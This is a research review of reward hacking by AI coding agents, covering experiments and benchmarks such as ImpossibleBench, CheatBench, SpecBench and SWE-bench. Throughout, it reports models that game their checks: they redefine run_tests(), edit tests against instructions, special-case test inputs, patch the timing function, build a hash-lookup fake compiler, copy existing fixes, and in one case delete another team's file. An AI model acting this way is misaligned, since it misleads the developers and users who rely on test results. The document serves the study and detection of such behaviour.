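Agarwal and colleagues measured a median speedup of 1.235 for the GPT-5.6 kernels that passed their stricter checks. A speedup of that size saves 0.6% of the total running time if the operation takes 3% of it, and 7.6% if the operation takes 40%. In the language models they profiled, 64% to 86% of the time went to operations for which expert kernels were already hard to beat. They projected savings of 1.3% to 2.5% for those models, compared with 8.6% for a recommendation model.

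Combining new kernels can also reveal errors. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took tasks from real AI models and compared coding agents' kernels with those used in production software. Five agents spent 6,900 hours on the tasks, and four of them achieved average speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times on individual levels of the benchmark. Some tasks were complete layers of a model, which call kernels for smaller operations. The agents had 71 winning layers when the smaller operations used production kernels. When the agents' own kernels replaced those, 26 of the 71 layers (37%) no longer gave correct results.

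Oliaro and colleagues then put each agent's winning kernels, two sets per agent, into 11 complete models, for a total of 110 trials. Only 22 trials ran correctly without changes. Most of the failures with a known cause came from conflicts with the software that compiles the model, or from input shapes that the isolated tests had never used. After the researchers removed the faulty kernels, the average speedup ranged from 0.96 to 1.25 times.

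The isolated scores also ranked the agents wrongly. At every level of the isolated tests, Claude Code did at least as well as KDA, an agent that uses the same Claude model with added steps for planning and review. But KDA scored three times as high in the complete models because its kernels worked in all 11 of them.

The order of work caused part of the problem. When the agents wrote the layers on top of their own finished kernels, they produced 80 correct winning layers instead of 45. They could therefore do better than their earlier results suggested, but they had no reason to make their kernels work together when the tests were isolated.

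### Proofs of correctness

In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) found that KernelBench's tests accept some faulty kernels and reject some correct ones. They argue that AI-written kernels should come with formal proofs, which cover every input. Using Kuiper, a framework for writing verified GPU programs, they produced verified kernels for all 100 of the benchmark's single-operation tasks, with AI agents writing almost all of the code.

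A second system, *LARK* (2026), proves that a kernel computes the same function as its PyTorch counterpart. AI agents write the proof, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, accepts or rejects it. The system verified nine of ten production kernels. The tenth contained a data race, in which parallel threads use the same memory without coordination, so the result can depend on their timing. A test may miss this if the threads happen to run in a harmless order. *LARK* also rejected every kernel that the researchers had deliberately altered to change its result.

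A proof of this kind rules out the ReLU shortcut, because a kernel that returns its input unchanged is wrong for negative numbers. But the kernel that returns a constant for the softmax of a single number is correct for every input, so a sound checker should accept it.

Rounding complicates what must be proved about a GPU kernel. A kernel often adds numbers in a different order from PyTorch, which can change the result in floating-point arithmetic but not in exact arithmetic. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. In a proof that treats the values as exact, the two calculations would be equal. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) instead reasons directly about floating-point values, which brings the proof closer to what the chip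 does.

A correctness proof also doesn't show that a kernel is fast. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), 46.6% of the kernels that passed the correctness tests were slower than PyTorch's standard mode. Running time depends on the chip, the input shape and the surrounding software, so a verified kernel still has to be timed as carefully as any other.

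## Unit tests as the reward in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, unlike the searches in most of the cases so far. An exploit that earns a reward on one problem can therefore spread to other problems, including ones the model could have solved without it. The reward often comes from unit tests, short pieces of code that call a function with a known input and report a failure if the output is wrong.

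### A model that could replace its own tests

A group of researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. They deliberately included a flaw in the test harness that a developer could easily introduce by mistake. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. If the model's code defined its own function with that name, that function replaced the harness's version and decided whether the model earned the reward. The prompt didn't mention this possibility.

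Each answer earned 3 points for passing the unit tests and 0.5 for using the requested code format. Training ran for 200 steps, and in each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems.

To tell exploits from honest failures, the researchers also ran every answer against the full LeetCode tests, which the model could not replace. They counted an answer as an exploit if it failed these tests but passed a version of run_tests() that the model had written. If an answer failed and the model had not written its own run_tests(), they counted it as an honest failure. Some answers passed the full tests but also replaced run_tests(), and they recorded these as correct answers with an attempted exploit.

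Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of its answers. In every run, exploits came to dominate its answers after about 80 to 100 steps. On new problems, the trained model used the exploit 79% of the time, and in another 14% it solved the problem but also replaced the tests. Some of its replacement test functions contained only a return statement, while others printed the results without checking them or tested only the easy examples in the problem description.

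The same model trained without the loophole had an exploit rate of about 0%, so the behaviour came from the reward and not from a misunderstanding of the prompt. The researchers also varied the function's name during testing, which rules out that the model had only memorised the word run_tests. Late in some runs, the model shifted from giving correct answers with replaced tests to replacing the tests without solving the problem. A correct solution adds no reward once the replaced tests guarantee it.

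### Penalising or removing exploits

The researchers tried two ways of using an exploit detector during training. A penalty subtracted 3 points from each flagged answer, which cancelled the reward for passing. Screening left flagged answers out of the update. They ran each version three times.

With a perfect detector, based on the full tests, the penalty kept exploits at about 0% and screening kept them at 0.9%. Both models also solved more problems than the one trained without the loophole, and the researchers could not explain why. Screening was slightly weaker because it doesn't penalize exploits. Correct answers that replaced the tests still earned their reward, so the model replaced the tests increasingly often.

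The results with imperfect detectors are more useful, because a developer with a perfect detector could use it as the reward and leave no loophole. These results depended on which mistakes the detector made. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was right about 80% of the time during training, and the penalty runs that used it ended with no exploits. When the researchers took the perfect detector and reversed 10% of its verdicts, exploits came to dominate one of the three penalty runs, and the average exploit rate was 15%. A language model acting as judge was right only about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of the exploits. Its penalties held exploits down, although its many false alarms made the trained model worse at solving problems. Across all detectors, the exploit rate rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

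The points explain why a detector that was 90% accurate could fail. An honest wrong answer in the right format earns 0.5. An exploit earns 0.5 if the detector catches it and 3.5 if not, so on average it earns

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

On a problem that the model cannot solve, exploiting the tests still pays better than failing honestly. If the detector catches a share c of exploits and the penalty is P, exploiting stops paying only when 3.5 − cP is less than 0.5, that is, when

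P > 3 / c.

The penalty has to exceed 3.33 points when c = 0.9 and 6 points when c = 0.5. False alarms raise the required penalty further because they lower the average reward for honest answers.

The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that asks for or permits the exploit, then removes the instruction afterwards. They hoped the model would connect the exploit with the instruction and stop using the exploit once the instruction was gone. Some models rarely used the exploit afterwards, while others used it almost always. The instruction that best prevented the exploit also reduced coding performance the most.

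### EleutherAI's negative result

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a similar project that mostly failed to produce exploits. EleutherAI assembled about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty checker. A secure checker graded the same answers, so the difference between the two rewards measured how much the model gained from the faults. The easiest exploit was to insert a particular piece of text as a comment. A harder one changed the test inputs before the harness used them to calculate the expected outputs.

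EleutherAI mainly trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3 and tried many variations of the method. The models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits, and EleutherAI considered such prompts too unlike normal training. In one run, the difference between the two rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Part of that difference came from genuine attempts at a solution that had bugs a limited test suite missed.

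EleutherAI suspected that Qwen 3 models do not readily carry exploits over from one problem to another. To check, it trained models directly on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and then tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The model families do seem to differ, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the model that learned to replace its LeetCode tests was also a Qwen 3 model, and a smaller one.

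### Why one model learned the exploit and others did not

The two projects differed in how widely each exploit worked. Replacing run_tests() earned the reward on every LeetCode problem, so each success made the model more likely to try it on the others. In EleutherAI's set, a trick that fooled one checker usually earned nothing from a checker with a different fault. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in their multiplication experiment, where wrong answers gained most when all the problems shared the same wrong answer.

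Also, training can reinforce an exploit only after it occurs. The LeetCode model at first tried to replace the tests in 0.09% of its answers. With 256 answers per step, that is about one attempt every four or five steps, or around 20 in the 80 to 100 steps before exploits took over. If the starting rate had been a hundred times lower and had stayed there, the 51,200 answers in a run would have contained 0.5 attempts on average, and many runs would have had none to reward.

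In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of earlier examples directly. Their models played an arithmetic game in which they had to reach a target using each given number once. For example, 2, 3 and 5 can make 25 as (2 + 3) × 5. The model received one file with the problem and another with the test, and could change either. It could therefore pass by finding a correct expression, changing the target, or rewriting the test so that it always passed.

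Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to exploit the test. Before applying reinforcement learning to the others again, they trained them on 15,599 answers from a stronger model, o4-mini. They had kept only answers that passed the test, as developers commonly do, but about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed through an exploit. The models still used almost no exploits when reinforcement learning began, but several learned to exploit the test within 100 steps, and one of these, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended with an exploit rate of 96.3%. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout, even though it had been trained on the same examples.

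The examples also affected the kind of exploit. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that had learned to exploit without examples, always changed the target. In further trials with 2,000 preparatory examples, models began exploiting sooner when 10% or 20% of the examples contained exploits than when 5% did.

According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic deliberately gave a pretrained model hints about exploits before training it on real programming tasks. The model learned to use the exploits during that training.

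Training reinforces a rare exploit more strongly when the task is harder. Suppose a passing answer gets a reward of 1 and the training method subtracts the average reward of the 16 answers to the same problem. If the other 15 answers fail, a single exploit counts for 1 − 1/16 = 15/16 in the update. If 12 of the others are correct, it counts for only 1 − 13/16 = 3/16, a fifth as much. The LeetCode researchers used no easy problems. In the arithmetic game, some models turned to exploits after they had stopped improving at the real task. Others switched to exploits even though they could already find correct solutions, so a model can learn to exploit a task that isn't hard for it.

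The loophole's visibility probably also matters. The LeetCode prompt named the function that the model had to replace, whereas EleutherAI disguised its hints as specifications, logs or error messages. But a fuller description does not always lead to more exploits. When the LeetCode prompt also explained that run_tests() checks the answers and reports an error if one is wrong, the exploit rate was about 21% instead of 79%, though the researchers ran this version only once. Because the two projects differed in all these respects at once, their results cannot show which difference mattered most.

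### Tests that contradict the task

Exploits are hard to measure in a finished model because someone has to inspect each passing program to find out whether it solves the task legitimately. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini avoided this problem by taking coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the written descriptions. If the description asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, for instance, the changed test might require it to report that 7 is not prime. The instructions told the model to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass is an exploit.

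The tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in large programs. In one version, the researchers changed a single expected output. In another, they kept the original test and added a contradictory one, so no ordinary function could pass both. A language model wrote the changes, and for SWE-bench the researchers discarded any changed test that the original repair or an empty patch could pass. The table shows the results for GPT-5 with the strictest instructions.

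| Tasks | Change to the tests | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | one expected output changed | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | contradictory test added | 1% |
| SWE-bench | one expected output changed | 76% |
| SWE-bench | contradictory test added | 54% |

GPT-5 was not the only model with high rates on SWE-bench. With one output changed, rates for the five models in the main comparison ranged from 39% to 76%. Some models edited the tests against instructions. Others recognised the exact test input and returned the required answer, or returned an object that counted as equal to anything. To pass two contradictory tests, some programs counted calls to the function and changed the answer on the second call. Bérczi's determinism test for ranking functions would have rejected those programs.

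Stricter instructions greatly reduced exploitation on the puzzles. With contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 had exploit rates above 85% when the prompt only told them to implement the description without modifying the tests. The strictest prompt, which also told them to stop if they found a faulty test, reduced the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On SWE-bench, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

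Hiding the tests brought the exploit rate close to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored their performance and prevented edits, but left the other exploits available. Language models that reviewed the work caught 86% to 89% of the exploits on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. If a detector in the LeetCode experiment had caught 42% of exploits, the penalty for an exploit worth 3 points would have had to exceed 7.1 for the expected penalty to outweigh the reward.

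The 76% rate measures how often GPT-5 exploits the tests when no honest answer can pass. In ordinary work many honest answers can pass, so the rate is not the share of GPT-5's ordinary passes that were exploits.

### Exploits in finished models

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found exploits in tasks that were not designed to provoke them. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that used bugs in the scoring code to get impossibly high scores. OpenAI's o3 used exploits in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. *ImpossibleBench* describes one method, which was to replace the function the harness used to read the time, so that a program appeared faster than it was. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the exploit rate reached 100% on some tasks where the model could read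 the scoring function.

METR also tried different instructions on one task, and Rogero reproduces the results. The original prompt produced exploits in 80% of runs. Asking the model not to cheat left the rate at 80%, asking it not to "reward hack" gave 70%, and asking it to use only the methods the designer probably intended gave 95%. The percentages are consistent with about 20 runs per prompt, so these differences could be due to chance. But none of the requests nearly eliminated the exploits.

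Such results cannot show how much of the behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, because companies do not publish the full training history of their models. In a more direct experiment that Rogero mentions, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 further and tested what it did when a user's instructions conflicted with what the grader preferred. As training progressed, o3 increasingly favoured the grader. More capable models generally used exploits more often in *ImpossibleBench*, but the newer Claude models did so less often than an older one.

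By late 2026, public benchmarks were measuring exploits across many kinds of work. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety, tested nine AI agents in ten categories, from mathematical proofs to chess. In most categories, the task makes clear that the agent should do its own work, and a planted clue leads to forbidden help such as an answer file. Trying to use the help counts as cheating even if the attempt fails, but finding the clue does not. The average cheating rate across the categories ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7.

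Gray Swan (2026), a security company, reported much lower figures for some recent models when it announced its own public tests in December. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes the measure as the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI had rates between 0.7% and 9.5%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the highest rate in the tests was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Individual rates are uncertain; Claude Opus 5.5's, for example, was 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

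### Why the rates differ

GPT-6 Astra has a rate of 47% in CheatBench, while Gray Swan reported rates of at most 9.5% for five models, including GPT-6 Astra. The two results are compatible because the tests create different incentives and count different actions.

CheatBench combines a hard assignment with a shortcut, and honest work often fails. In a protein design task, Claude Opus 5 had seven designs rejected before it opened a colleague's file. In the mathematics category, agents had to prove an open conjecture without opening a linked archive that claimed to contain a proof. Rates there ranged from 52% to 98%. Gray Swan uses more routine work. Faisal reports that it counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The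 agent met its target without looking for a hidden answer, so a test built around answer files would not have covered this mistake.

Small changes in wording can also alter what counts as cheating. In one chess task, agents were told that their ability to beat the best chess algorithms would be measured. Hoang (2026) found in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* that GPT-6 Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. When the prompt linked to a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model used the engine in none of 5 attempts. The model may have considered the engine a permitted tool, or the definition may simply have worked as a prohibition. When Phan and colleagues changed the chess prompt to describe games against other players, cheating fell sharply.

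They also found that the software around a model can affect its rate. Muse Spark 1.3's average rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6% when they replaced its developer's agent software with a general-purpose system. One part of the overall CheatBench score measures how far a model shifts its probability estimates towards the user's opinion, which is not an exploit of a checker.

CheatBench's software category is more relevant than its overall score for someone who trains models on unit tests. Agents had to repair a bug from its description, and looking for the existing repair, for example in the project's history, counted as cheating. Three agents had cheating rates of 0% in this category, although their overall rates were 11%, 47% and 72%. The highest rate in the category was 68%. But these figures measure copying, which a test suite cannot detect because the copied repair is correct. They do not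 show how often the same agents would write a wrong repair that passes weak tests.

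## SpecBench: large programs written to a visible test suite

Coding agents can now write programs of tens of thousands of lines, far more than a developer is likely to read. The developer usually has to trust a test suite, often the same one the agent was working to pass. SpecBench, which Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI published in May 2026, measures how well such programs do on tests the agent never saw.

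Its 30 tasks range from a parser for JSON, a common data format, to an operating system kernel. The researchers' own solutions to these two tasks have about 1,500 and 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, each of which checks a single feature. The researchers then run held-out tests that combine the same features, and calculate

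gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

SpecBench's held-out tests are deliberately harder than its visible tests, unlike the two test suites used to grade GenProg's repairs, which both covered the same small function. The specification warns that users will combine the features, and the researchers' solution to each task passes both the visible and held-out tests. A program that fully meets the specification should therefore have a gap of 0.

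### A database that could not combine its features

One task asks for a database that answers queries in SQL, the standard database language. Suppose one table lists Ana and Ben in department 1 and Cho in department 2, and another table gives the departments' names, Sales and Legal. A user asks for the name of every department with more than one employee. The database has to carry out three operations:

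1. JOIN matches each employee with a department name, which gives Ana–Sales, Ben–Sales and Cho–Legal.
2. GROUP BY collects the rows with the same department name, two for Sales and one for Legal.
3. HAVING removes the groups with only one row, which leaves Sales.

Agents often wrote separate code for each operation. The JOIN code could list employees with their departments, and the GROUP BY code could count employees by department number, so the visible tests passed. The combined query fails because the GROUP BY code looks for the department's name in the original employee table, which doesn't contain it, instead of in the JOIN's output.

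One such database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out tests, a gap of 65 points. The task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one counts for about 9 points and the gap is imprecise.

### Larger programs and stronger models

Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they ran with several other models. An outer search loop repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its program, and the researchers compared three versions of this loop. One, AIDE, branches out from the highest-scoring program so far. The other two revise a single program repeatedly; one returns the last version and the other returns the best.

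Most combinations of agent and loop came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points with each of the three loops. Codex had its highest held-out score with AIDE, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE, so no loop was best for every agent.

The gap tended to be larger for larger programs. It never exceeded 21 points on tasks where the researchers' solution had fewer than 10,000 lines. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one. The 90th-percentile gap, which a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in code size (the paper's abstract gives 28). Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

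Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of ways features can interact. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. But tasks in the smallest and largest size groups had about 50 visible tests each, even though the average solution was nine times as long in the largest group. The trend may therefore reflect fewer tests per line of code as much as any change in how agents work.

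Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, had smaller gaps. They did about as well as weaker models on the visible tests and better on the held-out ones. The study used models available in early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6, so current agents would probably have smaller gaps.

More searching did not reliably narrow the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the largest gaps often grew as the search went on. Once programs pass all the visible tests, the search does not favor those whose features also work together.

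### The 2,900-line "compiler"

In the most extreme exploit, Codex was asked to write a compiler for C, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Codex instead compiled the visible test programs with GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the programs' outputs in a table. Its own "compiler" computed a hash, a short identifier, from the text of each program it received, looked up the hash in the table, and produced instructions that printed the stored output.

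This 2,900-line program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE chose the lookup table because its visible score was higher, and a developer who saw only the visible scores would have done the same.

### Exploits and honest failures

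Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, but their inspection of the programs suggests that this label is too broad. They found that deliberate exploits were rare and that far more programs had features that did not work together or mishandled unusual cases. They write that the SQL database was not a deliberate attempt at reward hacking.

As with the sorting functions, removing an exploit lowers a program's score, while fixing an ordinary bug does not. The false compiler would pass almost no tests without its table. The database's fault is an ordinary bug, because the database would still pass every visible test if GROUP BY were fixed to find the joined columns.

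In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) turned this reasoning into a procedure. An AI agent has to check orders against delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. The table shows three scripted runs with six orders. The last column gives the visible score after Kezendirane undid any suspect action by restoring removed orders or clearing unsupported marks.

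| What the agent did | Visible score | Share of orders correct | Gap | Score after undoing suspect actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded all six orders, three of them with mistakes | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Recorded three orders and marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recorded three orders and removed the others from the list | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three runs have the same gap, but only the first keeps its score after the repair. The procedure still can't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion, and someone must first decide which actions are suspect. In a large program, a lookup table is an obvious candidate for removal, but a reviewer could easily overlook a special case within ordinary code.

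Another way to separate the causes is to measure the gap for a program that no one fitted to the visible tests. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, warns that a gap can also come from harder hidden cases, different scoring or noise. It therefore compares the agents' gap with the gap for fixed reference designs on the same tests. On a task about multistorey concrete buildings, the agents' gap was 0.107 reward points larger (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of this excess was associated with building size, which had more weight in the hidden set.

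Claude's C Compiler is a better guide than SpecBench's own reference solutions to how often an honest programmer would fail the tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 186,000-line program under human supervision. Its developers used a different test suite, so it could not have been written to exploit SpecBench's visible tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points. The reference solutions pass every test, which shows that the tests are fair but gives no estimate of an honest programmer's failure rate.

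Nearly all of that gap came from invalid C programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. Of the 299 held-out tests for this task, 61 check for such errors, while the visible tests cover features such as arithmetic and pointers. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but never rejected an invalid one would have a gap of about 20 points. Zhao and colleagues count this failure as reward hacking of the compiler's original test suite. But by the criterion above it is an omission rather than an exploit, because teaching the compiler to reject invalid programs would not lower its score on valid ones.

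Zhao and colleagues also added tests of combined features to the visible suite. On the SQL task, this reduced the average gap from 35 to 9 points, so the agents could apparently make the features work together once a test required it. The same change increased the gap by 25 points on the C compiler task and made little difference on several others. Zhao and colleagues think the combinations in those tasks were simply hard to get right.

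The results for stronger models also suggest that most of the gap in SpecBench comes from limited ability rather than exploits. More capable models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, whereas they generally had higher exploit rates in *ImpossibleBench*, where any pass is an exploit.

The size of the gap is also a poor measure of quality. Some compilers that did not work at all had a gap of 0, because they failed both sets of tests. Claude's C Compiler passed almost twice as many held-out tests as the 7,900-line compiler, but it had a larger gap, 14.5 points compared with 10. Anyone comparing agents therefore needs the held-out score as well.

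### What the gap means for a user

A database user gets failed queries whether the agent cheated or made a mistake, and the visible tests detect neither. The same problem occurs in smaller programs. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible functional and security test failed hidden ones. One of these programs, a web address checker, mishandled addresses with many subdomains.

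The same study shows why further rounds of revision may not help. In one setting, all 55 of a model's programs passed the visible tests, but five failed the hidden tests. The model received no error messages from the visible tests, so it left all the programs unchanged.

The cause matters more for fixing the problem. A developer can prevent lookup tables by screening the code or changing the test inputs often. Neither measure would make the database's features work together. That would take tests of combined features, a more capable model, or both.

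### Held-out tests and language-model judges

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) reached a less favourable view of held-out tests in *EvilGenie*. They gave coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. For each problem, they withheld a random 30% of the tests, up to ten. A language model then read the problem and the finished program, and classified the program as an exploit, a heuristic or an honest attempt. A heuristic is a shortcut that works on many inputs without solving the whole problem. For example, one program solved small inputs properly and returned 0 for all larger ones.

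Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. On review, the researchers classed seven as exploits, three as heuristics and four as honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Counting all fourteen as exploits would therefore have been wrong half the time. The held-out tests also failed to catch three of Claude Code's heuristics, which passed every test.

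GPT-5 did better as a judge. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, it caught every known exploit and raised one false alarm. On the other nine, where the tests contradicted the description or rejected valid answers, it missed two exploits and raised two false alarms. Gabor and colleagues concluded that held-out tests added little to a good judge. The evidence is thin because the comparison included only 12 exploits among 308 programs, and the researchers did not check all the programs that no method had flagged.

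In EvilGenie, the visible and held-out tests were random samples from the same set, so a shortcut that passed the visible tests usually passed the held-out ones too. This kind of split mainly catches programs that store the expected answers. SpecBench's held-out tests found many more failures than EvilGenie's because they checked combinations of features that the visible tests did not cover.

The programs also differed in size. A judge can read an entire solution to a contest problem, but a flaw in the SQL database may depend on code in several distant places. Gabor and colleagues expected judges to do worse on larger programs, as the reviewers in *ImpossibleBench* did.

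Finally, a judge could correctly decide that the SQL database was an honest attempt even though it fails. It therefore makes sense to use held-out tests to find programs that do not work and a judge to help explain why.

A judge can also describe an agent's behavior accurately and still reach the wrong verdict. Kezendirane tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as a judge on 25 runs in which an agent had raised its score by adding and completing orders that were not part of the task. The model usually described the extra orders accurately but never flagged them as manipulation, even when its instructions defined manipulation as raising the score without real progress. A simple check with two fixed rules also missed this exploit, though it caught every exploit it was written for.

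### Asking agents to review their own gains

The SpecBench researchers had already compared visible and hidden results in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Agents spent 100 steps improving code for a public score, and the researchers kept a private score for a more realistic use of the same code. They used two sets of tasks:

- **GPU kernels.** For 43 kernels, the public score was the speedup of the kernel on its own. The private score was the training speed of a complete model that used it.
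- **Contest problems.** For ten optimisation problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing, the public score used a few test cases and the private score used the full set.

The study counts a result as reward hacking if the public score improved but the private score did not. That happened in 73.8% of the kernel results and 46.8% of the contest results. On the kernel tasks, the gap between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a private gain grew as the search ran longer, from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

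Like SpecBench's gap, these percentages mix exploits with honest work. Some kernels were clearly exploits, such as those that disabled a calculation needed for training. But a correct kernel for a minor operation saves so little of a model's total running time that a small timing error could hide the gain, and the study would then count a real improvement as reward hacking.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether agents could detect their own reward hacking. At certain points, the agent reviewed the history of its changes and scores and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it decided that it was, later prompts included a warning. The table gives the share of results that counted as reward hacking, averaged over three models.

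| When the agent reviewed its work | GPU kernels | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement in the public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each improvement cut the rate on kernels by 19 points but raised it on contest problems by 21. Chance may have affected the results for random reviews, since there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help with kernels when reviewing 10% or 20% does not. In every version, the search still chose programs by their public scores, and the warning was only advice.

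A later experiment changed how the agents themselves were selected. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent repeatedly rewrote the code that controls another. Each rewrite was kept only if it improved the second agent's results on hidden data from machine learning, contest problems and agent design. The researchers then tested the agents on GPU kernels, which had played no part in the selection.

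The original agent's kernels counted as reward hacking in 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and training setup. The rate was 32% for the final agent and 39% for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent's kernels counted as reward hacking in about nine fewer combinations than the original agent's, but only about three fewer than the engineers' agent's.

Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites were responsible. One rewrite added a standing reminder that hidden data would decide the final score and that the agent should prefer methods likely to work on new cases. Another was meant to penalise suspiciously high scores, but when the researchers replayed it on the test runs, it never changed which program the agent chose.

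## SWE-bench Verified and other public benchmarks: flawed tests and their repair

Zhao and colleagues wrote SpecBench's hidden tests to catch failures that the visible tests miss. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for repairing software, instead reuses tests that programmers wrote to check one particular repair. Its scores became standard in announcements of new AI models, so errors in its checker affected how people compared them.

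### How a past fix becomes a task

SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and takes its 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or a request) that the project's developers have already resolved. They did so through a pull request, a proposed set of changes that contains the fix and usually some new tests. An agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own patch. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent does not see the tests. The harness applies the patch and runs two groups of them:

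- tests that fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix
- tests that pass both before and after the fix, which show whether the patch has broken anything else

The patch counts as correct if every test passes. GenProg relied on the same two groups, but it could run them throughout its search.

One task from Django, a framework for building websites, was to pass a password to a database program in a new way. The new method accepts only text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 patches by AI agents that leave out this conversion. Those patches would fail on a password stored as the number 12345, but all 25 passed because the project's test uses only the word "secret".

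In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The review was meant to remove vague descriptions, unreliable set-ups and tests that would reject a correct patch, all of which make scores too low. Many tests that inflate scores by accepting wrong patches, including the Django test, remained in the new version.

### Wrong patches that pass

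Researchers noticed early that the tests were weak. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined 251 patches that had passed every test. Some were wrong or incomplete, and others changed files unrelated to the issue.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, point out that SWE-bench's harness runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so it can pass incorrect patches. When they ran all the tests that each project's developers had written on the passing patches of three agents, 7.8% of the patches failed.

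A project's full test suite has gaps too. Wang, Pradel and Liu therefore asked a language model to write tests on which an agent's patch and the developers' fix behave differently, and it succeeded for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't always an error, because an issue often allows several correct fixes. The researchers inspected 77 of these differing patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong. From this they estimated that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong and that the agents' scores were therefore about 6 percentage points too high.

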